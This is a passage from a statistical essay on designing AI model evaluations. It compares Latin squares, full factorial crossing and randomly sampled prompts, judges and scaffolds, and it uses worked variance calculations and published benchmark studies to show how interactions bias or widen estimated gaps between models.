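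The argument against orthogonal arrays depends on interactions. Yates wrote that cases where interactions are certainly negligible are "rather rare". He warned that in designs for cotton-spinning experiments that used overlaid Latin squares, the supposed main effects also contained parts of interactions. He still thought such designs were useful for preliminary surveys with many factors, if there was good reason to expect small interactions.

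### Turning a hidden error into a result

The full factorial of the earlier three-model example tests each model on each prompt in all three languages. Averaging over the languages gives nine means, one for each pair of model and prompt. The interaction for a pair is

$$\text{pair mean} - \text{model mean} - \text{prompt mean} + \text{overall mean}.$$

Suppose prompt 3 adds 2 points for model A, 6 for B and 10 for C, and the model means are still 66, 70 and 74. The mean for prompt 3 is 76 and the overall mean is 70, so additivity predicts 74 + 76 − 70 = 80 for C on prompt 3. The actual mean is 84, so the interaction is +4. For A, the prediction is 72 and the actual mean is 68, an interaction of −4. C therefore leads A by 8 points on average but by 16 on prompt 3. We could not have detected this with the nine-run Latin square, which runs C on prompt 3 only once.

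Crossing can also show that additivity is a good approximation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge two models' answers to 500 prompts and crossed three features of the judge's instructions: the criteria, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict, and whether it received a description of the task. Four pairs of set-ups differed only in whether the judge reasoned first. In all four, asking for a verdict alone lowered one model's score by 3.4 to 4.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with a mean of 3.7, so the drop barely depended on the other two features. Either balanced half of the eight set-ups would have given a similar estimate (3.6 or 3.9), but a tester who ran only four set-ups could not have checked whether the drop depended on the other features.

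*PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how well models understand implied meaning, used a crossed design to decide which interactions to keep in its analysis. The gap between models of different origin changed with the language, even when any one of the seven models was left out. The choice of prompt had no detectable effect on average accuracy and no detectable interaction with language or model origin, so the researchers treated it as an additive effect. Testing for these interactions is better than assuming additivity from the start, although a test that groups models by origin could miss a prompt that suits one particular model.

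### Averaging over 32 prompts

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) used full factorials to study biases caused by the layout of a prompt. They tested older models (GPT-3, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Llama 3.1), so the sizes of the biases may not apply to current models.

In the main experiment, the model was given three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and had to choose whether the second or third set was closer to the first. Brucks and Toubia varied five features of the prompt: the type of label (letters or symbols), the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether the model had to explain its answer. Each feature had two levels, which gives $2^5 = 32$ prompts. Running every prompt on each of 180 groups of sets required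 5,760 answers.

The sets were random, so an unbiased model would choose the first option about half the time. GPT-4 chose it 63 percent of the time, and when the labels were letters it preferred B to C 74 percent of the time. Replacing letters with symbols weakened the label bias but raised the share of first-option choices from 54 to 73 percent. In a second experiment, telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random left that share at about 64 percent. Asking for an explanation had opposite effects on two model versions, reducing the order bias in GPT-4 but increasing it in GPT-3.

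Brucks and Toubia then took the majority answer across all 32 prompts for each group of sets. With this method, GPT-4 chose the second set 50.01 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 chose it 50.06 percent of the time. Each set comes first in half of the prompts and has each label equally often, so the order and label biases cancel by design, as prompt effects do in a Latin square. Four prompts that combined both set orders with both label orders would have achieved the same balance, so this result is only limited evidence for a full factorial. Brucks and Toubia recommend at least balancing order and labels when a full factorial is too costly. Measuring the interactions took more prompts, but a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 would have been enough to measure those between two features.

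### Two models in three roles

*EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) applied a full factorial design to a system that proposes research in Earth science. One model filters pairs of NASA datasets, a second writes a hypothesis that combines the datasets in a pair, and a third scores the hypothesis from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability and novelty. Either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 can fill each role, which gives eight combinations.

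The four combinations of filter and generator produced 40 hypotheses each. Both judges scored all 160 twice, once from the text alone and once with descriptions of the datasets, for 640 judgments in total. The choice of judge accounted for 25.1 percent of the variance in importance scores, while the filter and generator together accounted for 0.34 percent. The choice of judge also accounted for the largest share of the variance in novelty scores, at 6.0 percent. For tractability, whether the judge saw the dataset descriptions accounted for the largest share, at 15.8 percent, and the choice of judge accounted for 4.6 percent.

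Both judges scored the same hypotheses, so neither judge's scores could be higher just because it had received better ones. A field trial can't do this, because each plot receives only one of the treatments being compared. Having both judges score every hypothesis also took little extra work, because the second judge needed no new hypotheses.

Ghazanfari and colleagues planned to measure two-way interactions, but they report shares of variance only for the separate factors. The judge's interactions with the filter and generator were probably small, since GPT-5.2 scored importance about 0.6 points higher than Claude in nearly every combination. But the gap between the judges varied between hypotheses, and their importance scores had a correlation of just 0.35 when they saw only the text. The researchers call the rankings stable because 159 of the 160 hypotheses moved by at most two points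 across the judging conditions, but two points is a large change on a five-point scale.

### What full crossing costs

The main objection to running every combination is the number of runs, which multiplies with each new factor. Five models, five prompts, ten languages, four scaffolds and five repeats make 5 × 5 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 5,000 runs. At 500 questions per run, that is 2.5 million answers, and a sixth prompt would add another 1,000 runs. Factors with only two levels need fewer runs. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, covered every subset of five scaffold components with 32 configurations. The runs beyond a moderate design may also add little precision. For one safety benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projected that going from a moderate design to the full factorial would reduce the standard error by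 only another 5 percent.

Yates partly answered this objection. In a sugar-beet trial with three levels of each of three fertilisers, he analysed a single copy of the 27 combinations and estimated the noise from interactions that experience suggested were small. In the AI example, dropping the repeats leaves 1,000 runs. Main effects use 20 degrees of freedom and two-factor interactions use 139, which leaves 840 for estimating the noise. But this noise estimate is too large if the remaining interactions are real, as Sengupta found with a similar shortcut.

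Advocates of full crossing also propose shorter question sets. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a method that cut MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. At 100 questions per run, the 5,000 runs need 500,000 answers, about as many as 36 runs on the full benchmark.

This trade makes sense when conditions cause more of the error than questions do. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that when a language model does the scoring, adding questions cannot remove one component of the error. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measured a case where the interaction between models and the text around the test items had 13.4 times the variance of the interaction between models and items. Averaging over more versions of that text made the results more reliable, while averaging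 over more items barely helped.

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) ran a preliminary test that crossed 20 questions with five prompting strategies, five models, two languages and three repeats, for 3,000 responses. The differences between strategies were small and inconsistent, so the main study used only one strategy. However, 20 questions are too few to rule out a moderate interaction. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) instead ran each of 100 prompt templates on only some of the questions and estimated the missing scores. This took as much compute as two ordinary evaluations, but the result depends on the statistical model used to estimate the missing scores.

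Using fewer tasks helps much less with agent benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that some conventional benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, compared with 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks. Agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task can take many steps. Ndzomga collected the costs below in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The last column multiplies the median by 500, the number of runs needed for five models, five prompts, four scaffolds and five repeats, without varying the language.

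| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one run | Cost of 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $11,000 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $70,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | $163 | $81,500 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $138,000 |

The most expensive GAIA run cost $2,829, and 500 runs at that price would cost $1.4 million.

Ndzomga found that testers could drop 44 to 70 percent of tasks by keeping only those that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. The shorter sets still ranked agents well, even with unfamiliar scaffolds, but were worse at predicting their scores. The best methods explained 90 percent of the variation in full scores when the scaffolds were familiar, but only 65 percent when they were new. This seriously limits their use in a factorial experiment, because measuring an interaction requires knowing how far apart the models score under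 each scaffold, as well as their order.

Crossing models with scaffolds may also be most necessary in these expensive tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a scaffold built for reproducing published research beat a general-purpose one in nine of 12 runs on that task. The better scaffold may therefore depend on the model, although the differences could be due to chance because each pairing was run only once. *EarlyEval* (2026) reduces the expense in a different way, by stopping each agent partway through a task and predicting the outcome. The tester then has to assume that the predictions are equally accurate for every model and scaffold, since any difference in accuracy would look like an interaction between the two.

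## The case for sampling conditions at random

A full factorial with four prompts shows how models score on those four prompts, but most people who read the result will use others. The third approach therefore treats a test's prompts and questions as a sample and aims to estimate each model's average score over the wider population they came from, with a margin of error that accounts for which ones happened to be drawn. Which population the average should cover is a separate dispute. Exact balance matters less in this approach because it makes the four prompts count equally for every model but doesn't show how the models would score on other prompts.

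### What the margin of error covers

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for test questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the questions that might have been in it. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 400 of 500 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent, with no uncertainty. As an estimate of its generalized accuracy, 80 percent has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, because another 500 questions could have been harder or easier.

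The team tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So a tester has to decide which kind of accuracy to report before calculating an interval.

Statisticians call a factor *fixed* if its levels are the only ones of interest and *random* if they represent a larger set. A company that supports only English and German would treat language as fixed. A *mixed model* includes both kinds of factor. Keller and colleagues used a version for right-or-wrong answers. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data.

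### How each source of error shrinks

*Generalizability theory* extends this reasoning to several random factors at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational measurement. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the pupil, the essay task and the rater. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both tasks and raters as random, because the researchers wanted conclusions that would hold beyond the ones they used. They had only two human raters and two tasks of each type.

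In a test of AI models, the score of model $m$ on item (question) $i$ with prompt $v$ is

$$y_{ivm} = \mu + \alpha_i + \varphi_v + \lambda_m + (\alpha\varphi)_{iv} + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\varphi\lambda)_{vm} + \varepsilon_{ivm}.$$

The terms after the overall mean $\mu$ are the effects of the item, the prompt and the model, their three pairwise interactions, and the residual. Each random term has a variance component, which measures how much it varies from one draw to the next.

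If two models answer the same $I$ items with the same $P$ prompts, the item effects, the prompt effects and the item-by-prompt interactions are the same for both models and cancel from the gap between them. The rest do not. The variance of the gap is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{P \times I}\right).$$

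Each variance component is divided by the number of levels the test averages over. The model-by-prompt component is divided only by the number of prompts, so adding items does not reduce it.

For example, suppose each answer is scored 0 or 100 and the three components are 4, 400 and 900. The first component means that a typical prompt raises or lowers a model's score by 2 points relative to other models.

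| Prompts | Items | Answers per model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 1.5 |

With one prompt, the standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{2 \times 4} = 2.8$ points. Going from 500 items to 10,000 lowers it by only 0.8 points. Using four prompts on the original 500 items gives a smaller standard error with a fifth as many evaluations.

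To use the formula, the tester first estimates the components from a pilot. If every model answers every item with every prompt, an ordinary analysis of variance is enough. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that for such balanced data it gives the same components as restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method of fitting mixed models. The tester then puts other numbers of prompts and items into the formula to predict the error of plans nobody has run, a projection known in generalizability theory as a *decision study*.

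Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same kind of floor in 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability with the *generalizability coefficient*,

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \text{error variance}},$$

which is 1 when differences in score reflect only lasting differences between models. If true scores in the example above had a variance of 9, a test with one prompt and unlimited items would reach 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69, and four prompts would raise that limit to 0.90.

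In nine of the benchmarks, the coefficient for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Using infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark covered only two or three scaffolds, and adding tasks cannot average out how well a model happens to suit the scaffolds tested. The same data gave a coefficient of at least 0.935 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold. A buyer who will deploy one of those pairs unchanged can therefore trust the ranking of pairs, even though it is a poor guide to the models on their own.

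### Judges, prompts and questions in Messing's data

Solomon Messing applied the method to the whole testing process in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. His equation is the one above plus temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), the interactions of temperature with items and prompts, and a separate term for noise between repeats. Different scaffolds count as different prompts.

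Messing treats items and prompts as random, and models and temperatures as fixed because testers usually choose them on purpose. But his projections still count differences between judge models as a source of error, which shrinks as judges are added. For a tester who cares only about one particular panel of judges, the resulting intervals are too wide. In his simulations, they contained the true value 99 to 100 percent of the time instead of 95.

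His first data set came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three language models judged whether 141 responses from four other models were safe. About 94 percent were, and most of the disagreement was over the few borderline cases. The table shows what contributed to the variance of the average safety score.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
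| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The main effect of prompt wording was under 0.5 percent. The combined share of the three judge terms stayed between 68 and 83 percent when any one judge was left out, so no single judge explains the result.

Messing then projected the standard error and cost of 360 possible plans. Three of them show how quickly the returns diminish.

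| Plan for 141 items | Judgments | Relative cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 judge | 141 | 1 | Baseline |
| 3 prompts, 3 judges | 1,269 | 9 | 49% lower |
| 5 prompts, 3 judges, 8 repeats (full factorial) | 16,920 | 120 | A further 5% lower |

The last two plans use the same three judges, so comparing them shows that more prompts and repeats would add little, but not whether a fourth or fifth judge would help.

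These figures also describe the error in an overall safety score, not in the gap between models. A strict judge lowers every model's score, so much of the 43.8 percent would cancel if the same judges graded all the models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the related criticism that Messing's analysis treats the item as the thing being measured, which answers a question about label quality. A comparison of models depends on whether some judges favour some models, and Messing says his equation leaves out that interaction. The judge's share matters most when a model has to clear an absolute threshold, such as 95 percent safe responses.

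MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing ran three models on 200 of its questions with four prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance of the mean, and the question-by-model interaction for another 10.5 percent. The three prompt terms together accounted for 2.7 percent, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across prompts.

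That small share partly reflects the number of questions. With all 14,000 questions in MMLU, the variance due to questions would be 70 times smaller, while the main effect of the prompts would stay the same size. The recommended plan, based on the projection, was therefore to add questions first and prompts later. In a simulation with a limited pool of questions, a plan with a single prompt stopped improving once it had used them all. The recommended plan then added new prompts, and at large budgets its error was about half as large.

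In a third data set, confidence intervals became less reliable as the sample grew. Messing had three judges, with five prompts each, choose between pairs of chatbot responses, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. He then calculated ordinary 95 percent intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 pairs of responses their coverage was reasonable, but with 2,000 they contained the truth only 78 percent of the time, because they had narrowed around the answer that one judge and one prompt would give. Intervals that also accounted for variation between judges and prompts contained the truth at least 95 percent of the time.

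His analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, is the most directly relevant to comparing models. It covers 17 models and six scaffolds. The model-by-scaffold interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are tested with a single scaffold, this alone puts a margin of error of about 10 points either way on the gap between them. The published intervals, which count only the variation between repeated runs, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none once scaffold variation is included.

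### A new draw for every question

Running four prompts on every question takes four times as many model calls as running one. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead picks a new task description, prompt format, set of option labels and set of worked examples at random for each question.

The reason this helps is that a shared prompt makes errors line up. If a prompt suits a model, it tends to raise the model's score on every question, so those errors do not cancel. For $n$ answers with variance $v$ and an average correlation $r$ between them, the variance of the mean is

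$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $vr$ instead of zero. In the earlier example, $v$ is 4 + 400 + 900 = 1,304 and $r$ is 4 / 1,304, or about 0.003. With 2,000 questions, even that small correlation accounts for most of the error. Drawing a separate prompt at random for each question, and using it for both models, reduces the standard error of the gap from 3.0 points to 1.1 with no extra answers.

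Li and colleagues found much larger correlations. Redrawing the settings reduced the average correlation between questions from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. With redrawing, they needed about three runs instead of 6.5 to bring the standard deviation of a score down to 2 points. The older method in that comparison varied only one kind of setting, so part of the reduction came from varying several. On all four benchmarks they tried, redrawing also made two models less likely to swap places by chance.

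When conditions are drawn at random for hundreds of questions, there is little need to enforce balance. If a tester picks one of four templates at random for each of 500 questions, each template will appear about 125 times, give or take 10. If the templates' average effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and each model gets its own draws, the uneven counts add only about 0.2 points of error to the gap between two models. Giving both models the same draws removes this error. However, a single pass may use each combination of settings only once, so a tester cannot tell from it which prompt suits which model.

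PromptEval, the 2024 method from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* that estimates scores on 100 templates from a fraction of the answers, combined random choice with balance. At each step it picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then a question with the fewest, and breaks ties at random. Its simplest version fills in the missing answers by assuming that the probability of a correct answer is

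$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_v - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_v$ is how favourable template $v$ is and $\beta_i$ is how hard question $i$ is. This is additivity on a different scale. PromptEval fits the equation to one model at a time, so it allows a template to suit one model more than another, but not to help with some questions more than others. The researchers left open how to choose the templates in the first place.

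### Hand-picked prompts

A weak point of this approach is that testers rarely draw prompts from any population. They write three or four sensible ones, which are probably more alike than real users' prompts, and this would make the estimated variance due to prompts too small.

Messing's MMLU result shows how much can depend on one prompt. He excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, after many responses ran on until they were cut off. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong, the prompt terms would have accounted for 70 percent of the variance instead of 2.7 percent.

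He excluded it under a rule that all variants must keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. But researchers disagree about which variants to exclude. Messing advises against mixing direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, whereas *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one that imitates document retrieval as samples from one population of common strategies. The choice of judges raises the same problem. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the highest coefficient that one judge could reach on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with unlimited questions, was 0.600 for a population of nine judges. Removing three judges that the researcher had included as probes, one of them deliberately weak, raised it to 0.798.

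*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) defines a population of prompts and then samples from it at random. The tester lists the ways in which a prompt may change without changing its meaning, such as its phrasing, its spacing or the order of its examples, and software generates the combinations. The tester then runs one reference model on 100 random prompts and uses the results as an estimate for the whole population. Next, the tester looks for the smallest number of prompts for which the mean and variance of the scores come within 0.01 of that estimate at least 90 percent of the time, and runs every other model on that many. This number varied with both the benchmark and the model, so there is no standard sample size.

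When prompts are drawn at random from a generator that somebody wrote, the margin of error covers only other prompts from that generator. Extending it to users' own prompts requires a further argument. If a tester has only four hand-picked prompts, it is still better to include the variation between them in the margin of error, because leaving it out means assuming that it is zero, which is a stronger assumption than treating the four as roughly a random sample.

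### Too few levels to measure the spread

A second objection is that a handful of prompts gives a poor estimate of a variance, even if they are drawn truly at random. The table assumes that prompt effects are normally distributed and that question noise is negligible. Its last column applies when a tester measures the gap between two models once per prompt, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those gaps.

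| Prompts | Range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Half-width of 95% interval for the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 2.5 s |
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 | 1.6 s |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0.7 s |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 0.5 s |

With four prompts, the true spread could be nearly four times the estimate. An interval based on the $t$ distribution allows for this, but it is so wide that the test may be inconclusive. An interval that uses a multiplier of 1.96 is about 40 percent too narrow. The same limits apply to judges. Messing's safety data came from only three judges, so his exact percentages are much less certain than the broad finding that judges matter more than wording on that benchmark.

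The best remedy is to use more levels, which are easy to add for prompts. A tester with 2,000 answers per model can spread them over 20 prompts as easily as over four, as long as each question doesn't have to be asked with every prompt. Scaffolds cost much more to build and run, so researchers turn to statistical methods for them.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian mixed models and recommends them even for fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. These models use *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls noisy estimates further. If true prompt effects have a variance of 4 and one prompt's measured effect has an error variance of 12, the estimate is 4 / (4 + 12), or a quarter, of the measured effect. A measured gain of 8 points then becomes an estimated gain of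 2.

Bayesian models also need a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before the data come in, and critics call this subjective. Luettgau and colleagues respond that a prior is stated openly, so others can challenge it, and that testers can simulate data from it to check whether it implies anything absurd. But the fewer levels a factor has, the more the result depends on the prior. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average fell closer to the reasoning score, while the Bayesian estimate of overall performance fell midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval. The width of that interval depends a good deal on the prior, because two domains provide very little information about how much domains in general differ.

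Hardy and colleagues found the same limit with scaffolds. They estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is complete agreement. For Online Mind2Web, which had two scaffolds, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.577. They also fitted nine benchmarks together, so that models and scaffolds that appear in several could inform the estimates for all. This works only where the benchmarks overlap. If two groups of results have no model or scaffold in common, any comparison between them rests on the prior alone.

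Sampling more levels of a factor does not correct an error that all the levels share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a judge that favours answers because of their position. If every judge in the population prefers the first answer, drawing 50 judges instead of three will produce a narrow interval around a biased score. The tester also has to vary the order of the answers.

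## What interactions do to the estimated difference between models

The nine-run Latin square recovered the true gaps between models A, B and C because the example contained no interactions. The model means were 66, 70 and 74; prompts 1 to 3 added −6, 0 and +6 points; languages 1 to 3 added +5, 0 and −5; and the residual was zero. When interactions are added one at a time, some don't change the model means, but others can eliminate the estimated gap without being detectable in the data.

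### A prompt that suits one model

Suppose model A scores 3 points higher on prompt 1 than the separate effects predict, and 3 points lower on prompt 3. Model C does the reverse, and model B scores as predicted. C's true lead over A is then 2 points on prompt 1, 8 on prompt 2 and 14 on prompt 3.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A: 68 | B: 64 | C: 60 | 64 |
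| Prompt 2 | B: 75 | C: 74 | A: 61 | 70 |
| Prompt 3 | C: 88 | A: 69 | B: 71 | 76 |
| Language mean | 77 | 69 | 64 | 70 |

A's mean is still (68 + 61 + 69) / 3 = 66, and the means for B and C are still 70 and 74. Each model is tested on each prompt once, so its gains and losses cancel.

The language estimates do change. Language 1 looks 2 points easier than it is, because models A and C were both tested there with their best prompts. Languages 2 and 3 each look 1 point harder than they are. This would mislead a tester who wanted to rank the languages, but it doesn't harm the comparison of models.

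The interaction moved four of the nine scores by 3 points each, so its sum of squares is 4 × 3² = 36, split equally between the languages and the residual. The residual has 2 degrees of freedom, so its mean square rises from 0 to 9. The ratio of the models' mean square to the residual mean square is now 48 / 9 = 5.33, below the 19 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval for C's lead over A is 8 ± 10.5 points. The estimate of 8 points is exactly right, but the tester would conclude that the gap could easily be chance.

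A different model-by-prompt interaction could leave the residual at zero. If each model gained 4 points on the prompt it was given in language 1 and lost 4 on the one it was given in language 3, the whole interaction would appear as a difference between languages, and the model means would still be correct.

The residual of a 3 by 3 Latin square contains parts of all three two-factor interactions, and we cannot tell from the nine runs which interaction is responsible for its size. In *Model 4.1 Latin square variant*, Doncaster and Davey analyse such a square with four observations in each cell. The repeats give 27 degrees of freedom for pure noise, with a mean square of 3.69. The mean square for interactions is 16.70, with 2 degrees of freedom, so interactions are probably present. But they note that the two-factor interactions cannot be separated unless one factor has negligible interactions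 with both of the others.

Their figures also show how much the choice of error term matters. The factor with the largest effect has a mean square of 99.36, which is 27 times the mean square for noise but only 6 times the one for interactions. With 2 and 2 degrees of freedom, a ratio of 6 is far below the significance threshold of 19. AI testers face the same choice, because the spread of answers within each run gives them a separate estimate of noise. Using that estimate would make the 8-point gap in the example above statistically significant, but the error term would then omit the one two-factor interaction that can shift the model means.

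### A prompt that suits one language

That interaction is between the two nuisance factors. A prompt template might translate well into one language and clumsily into another, which would help or hurt every model alike.

A different interaction could replace the first one. All three models might gain 4 points with prompt 1 in language 1, prompt 2 in language 3 and prompt 3 in language 2, and lose 4 points with prompt 1 in language 3, prompt 2 in language 2 and prompt 3 in language 1. Each prompt and each language has one gain and one loss, so the prompt and language averages stay the same. But this square tests model A in the three cells with gains and model C in the three cells with losses.

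| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A: 69 | B: 64 | C: 59 | 64 |
| Prompt 2 | B: 75 | C: 70 | A: 65 | 70 |
| Prompt 3 | C: 81 | A: 76 | B: 71 | 76 |
| Language mean | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |

All three models now have a mean of 70, so C's 8-point lead has disappeared. The residual is still zero, because every score can be predicted exactly from the prompt and language means. For prompt 1 in language 1, the predicted score is 64 + 75 − 70 = 69. The tester would conclude that the models are equally good and would have no reason in the nine scores to doubt it. If the interaction were twice as large, A would appear to lead C by 8 points.

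A full factorial would test every model on all nine combinations of prompt and language, and the means would be 66, 70 and 74. The Latin square misestimates the differences between models because it aliases them with part of the prompt-by-language interaction. Sengupta warned of the same problem in his training study, where a small measured effect could hide two large ones with opposite signs.

Textbooks usually state the assumption differently. The *Field Guide to the R Mixed Model Wilderness* requires that rows and columns do not interact with the treatments. A tester who checked only that condition would find no problem in this example, because every model responds to the prompts and languages in the same way. The condition matters for the significance test, as the first example showed, but the estimated gap depends on whether rows interact with columns.

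The example is a worst case. In a square of size $t$, the prompt-by-language interaction has $(t-1)^2$ degrees of freedom, of which $t-1$ are confounded with the comparison of models and the other $(t-1)(t-2)$ go into the residual. If the tester draws the square at random, on average $1/(t-1)$ of the interaction's sum of squares is confounded with the comparison of models. That is a half for three models, a third for four and a quarter for five.

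### Why some interactions cancel and others do not

The true score of model $k$ with prompt $i$ in language $j$ can be written as

$$\mu + \rho_i + \gamma_j + \tau_k + (\rho\tau)_{ik} + (\gamma\tau)_{jk} + (\rho\gamma)_{ij} + (\rho\gamma\tau)_{ijk}.$$

The first four terms are those of the additive equation. The next three are the interactions of model with prompt, model with language and prompt with language, and the last is the three-way interaction. Each term except $\mu$ sums to zero over any one of its subscripts.

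A Latin square tests model $k$ with prompt $i$ in just one language, which we can call $j(i)$. As $i$ runs through the prompts, $j(i)$ runs through the languages, taking each one once. In the average over the model's $t$ runs, the terms $(\rho\tau)_{ik}$ therefore include every prompt once and add up to zero. The terms $(\gamma\tau)_{jk}$ include every language once and also add up to zero. Apart from random noise, the average is

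$$\mu + \tau_k + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i}\left[(\rho\gamma)_{i,j(i)} + (\rho\gamma\tau)_{i,j(i),k}\right].$$

The remaining sum covers only $t$ of the $t^2$ combinations of prompt and language, and those $t$ values need not cancel. So in a fixed square, interactions between the model and a single nuisance factor drop out of the comparison of models, but interactions between the two nuisance factors and three-way interactions remain.

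A software fault can produce a three-way interaction. Suppose the code that extracts the answers fails only for model C with prompt 3 in language 1, which lowers C's score there by 30 points. C's true average over all nine conditions falls by 3.3 points. The square above tests C in only three conditions, including that one, so C's estimated mean falls by 10 points. In a square that put A in that cell, the fault would not affect C's estimated mean.

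In plans of strength 2, an interaction between any two nuisance factors may bias the comparison of models, and each added factor creates more such pairs. Two nuisance factors form one pair, three form three and four form six. Lin and Stufken discuss a plan that fits seven two-level factors into 16 runs. The seven factors have 128 effects, counting the overall mean, and the plan sorts these into 16 groups of eight. The estimate for the first factor combines its main effect with seven other effects, so the tester can read it as the main effect only if the interactions in the sum are negligible.

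### What shuffling the square changes

If the tester picks one of the twelve possible squares at random, the prompt-by-language interaction no longer favours any model on average. It helps A in some squares and C in others. The table below lists the results for the example, in which C's true lead over A is 8 points.

| Number of squares | Estimated lead of C over A | Residual mean square |
|---|---|---|
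| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 |

The twelve estimates average 8, so the procedure is unbiased. But shuffling has turned the bias into variance, because the tester runs only one square and half of the twelve estimates are off by 4 or 8 points.

Neyman worked out that variance in 1935. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, confirm his formula, and the full proof is in Sabbaghi and Rubin's *Supplement to “Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and its Consequences”*. For two models $k$ and $l$, the variance of the estimated difference is

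$$\frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{t} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_l^2}{t-1} + \frac{2r\,\sigma_k\sigma_l}{(t-1)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the random noise in a run, and $\sigma_k^2$ measures how much the two terms that did not cancel, $(\rho\gamma)_{ij} + (\rho\gamma\tau)_{ijk}$, vary over the $t^2$ combinations of prompt and language. The correlation between these terms for the two models is $r$. Interactions between the model and a single nuisance factor do not appear in the formula. In the example there is no noise, $\sigma_k^2$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are both 96 / 9 = 10.7, and $r$ is 1 because the interaction is the same for every model. The variance is 10.7 + 5.3 = 16, so the standard deviation is 4 points.

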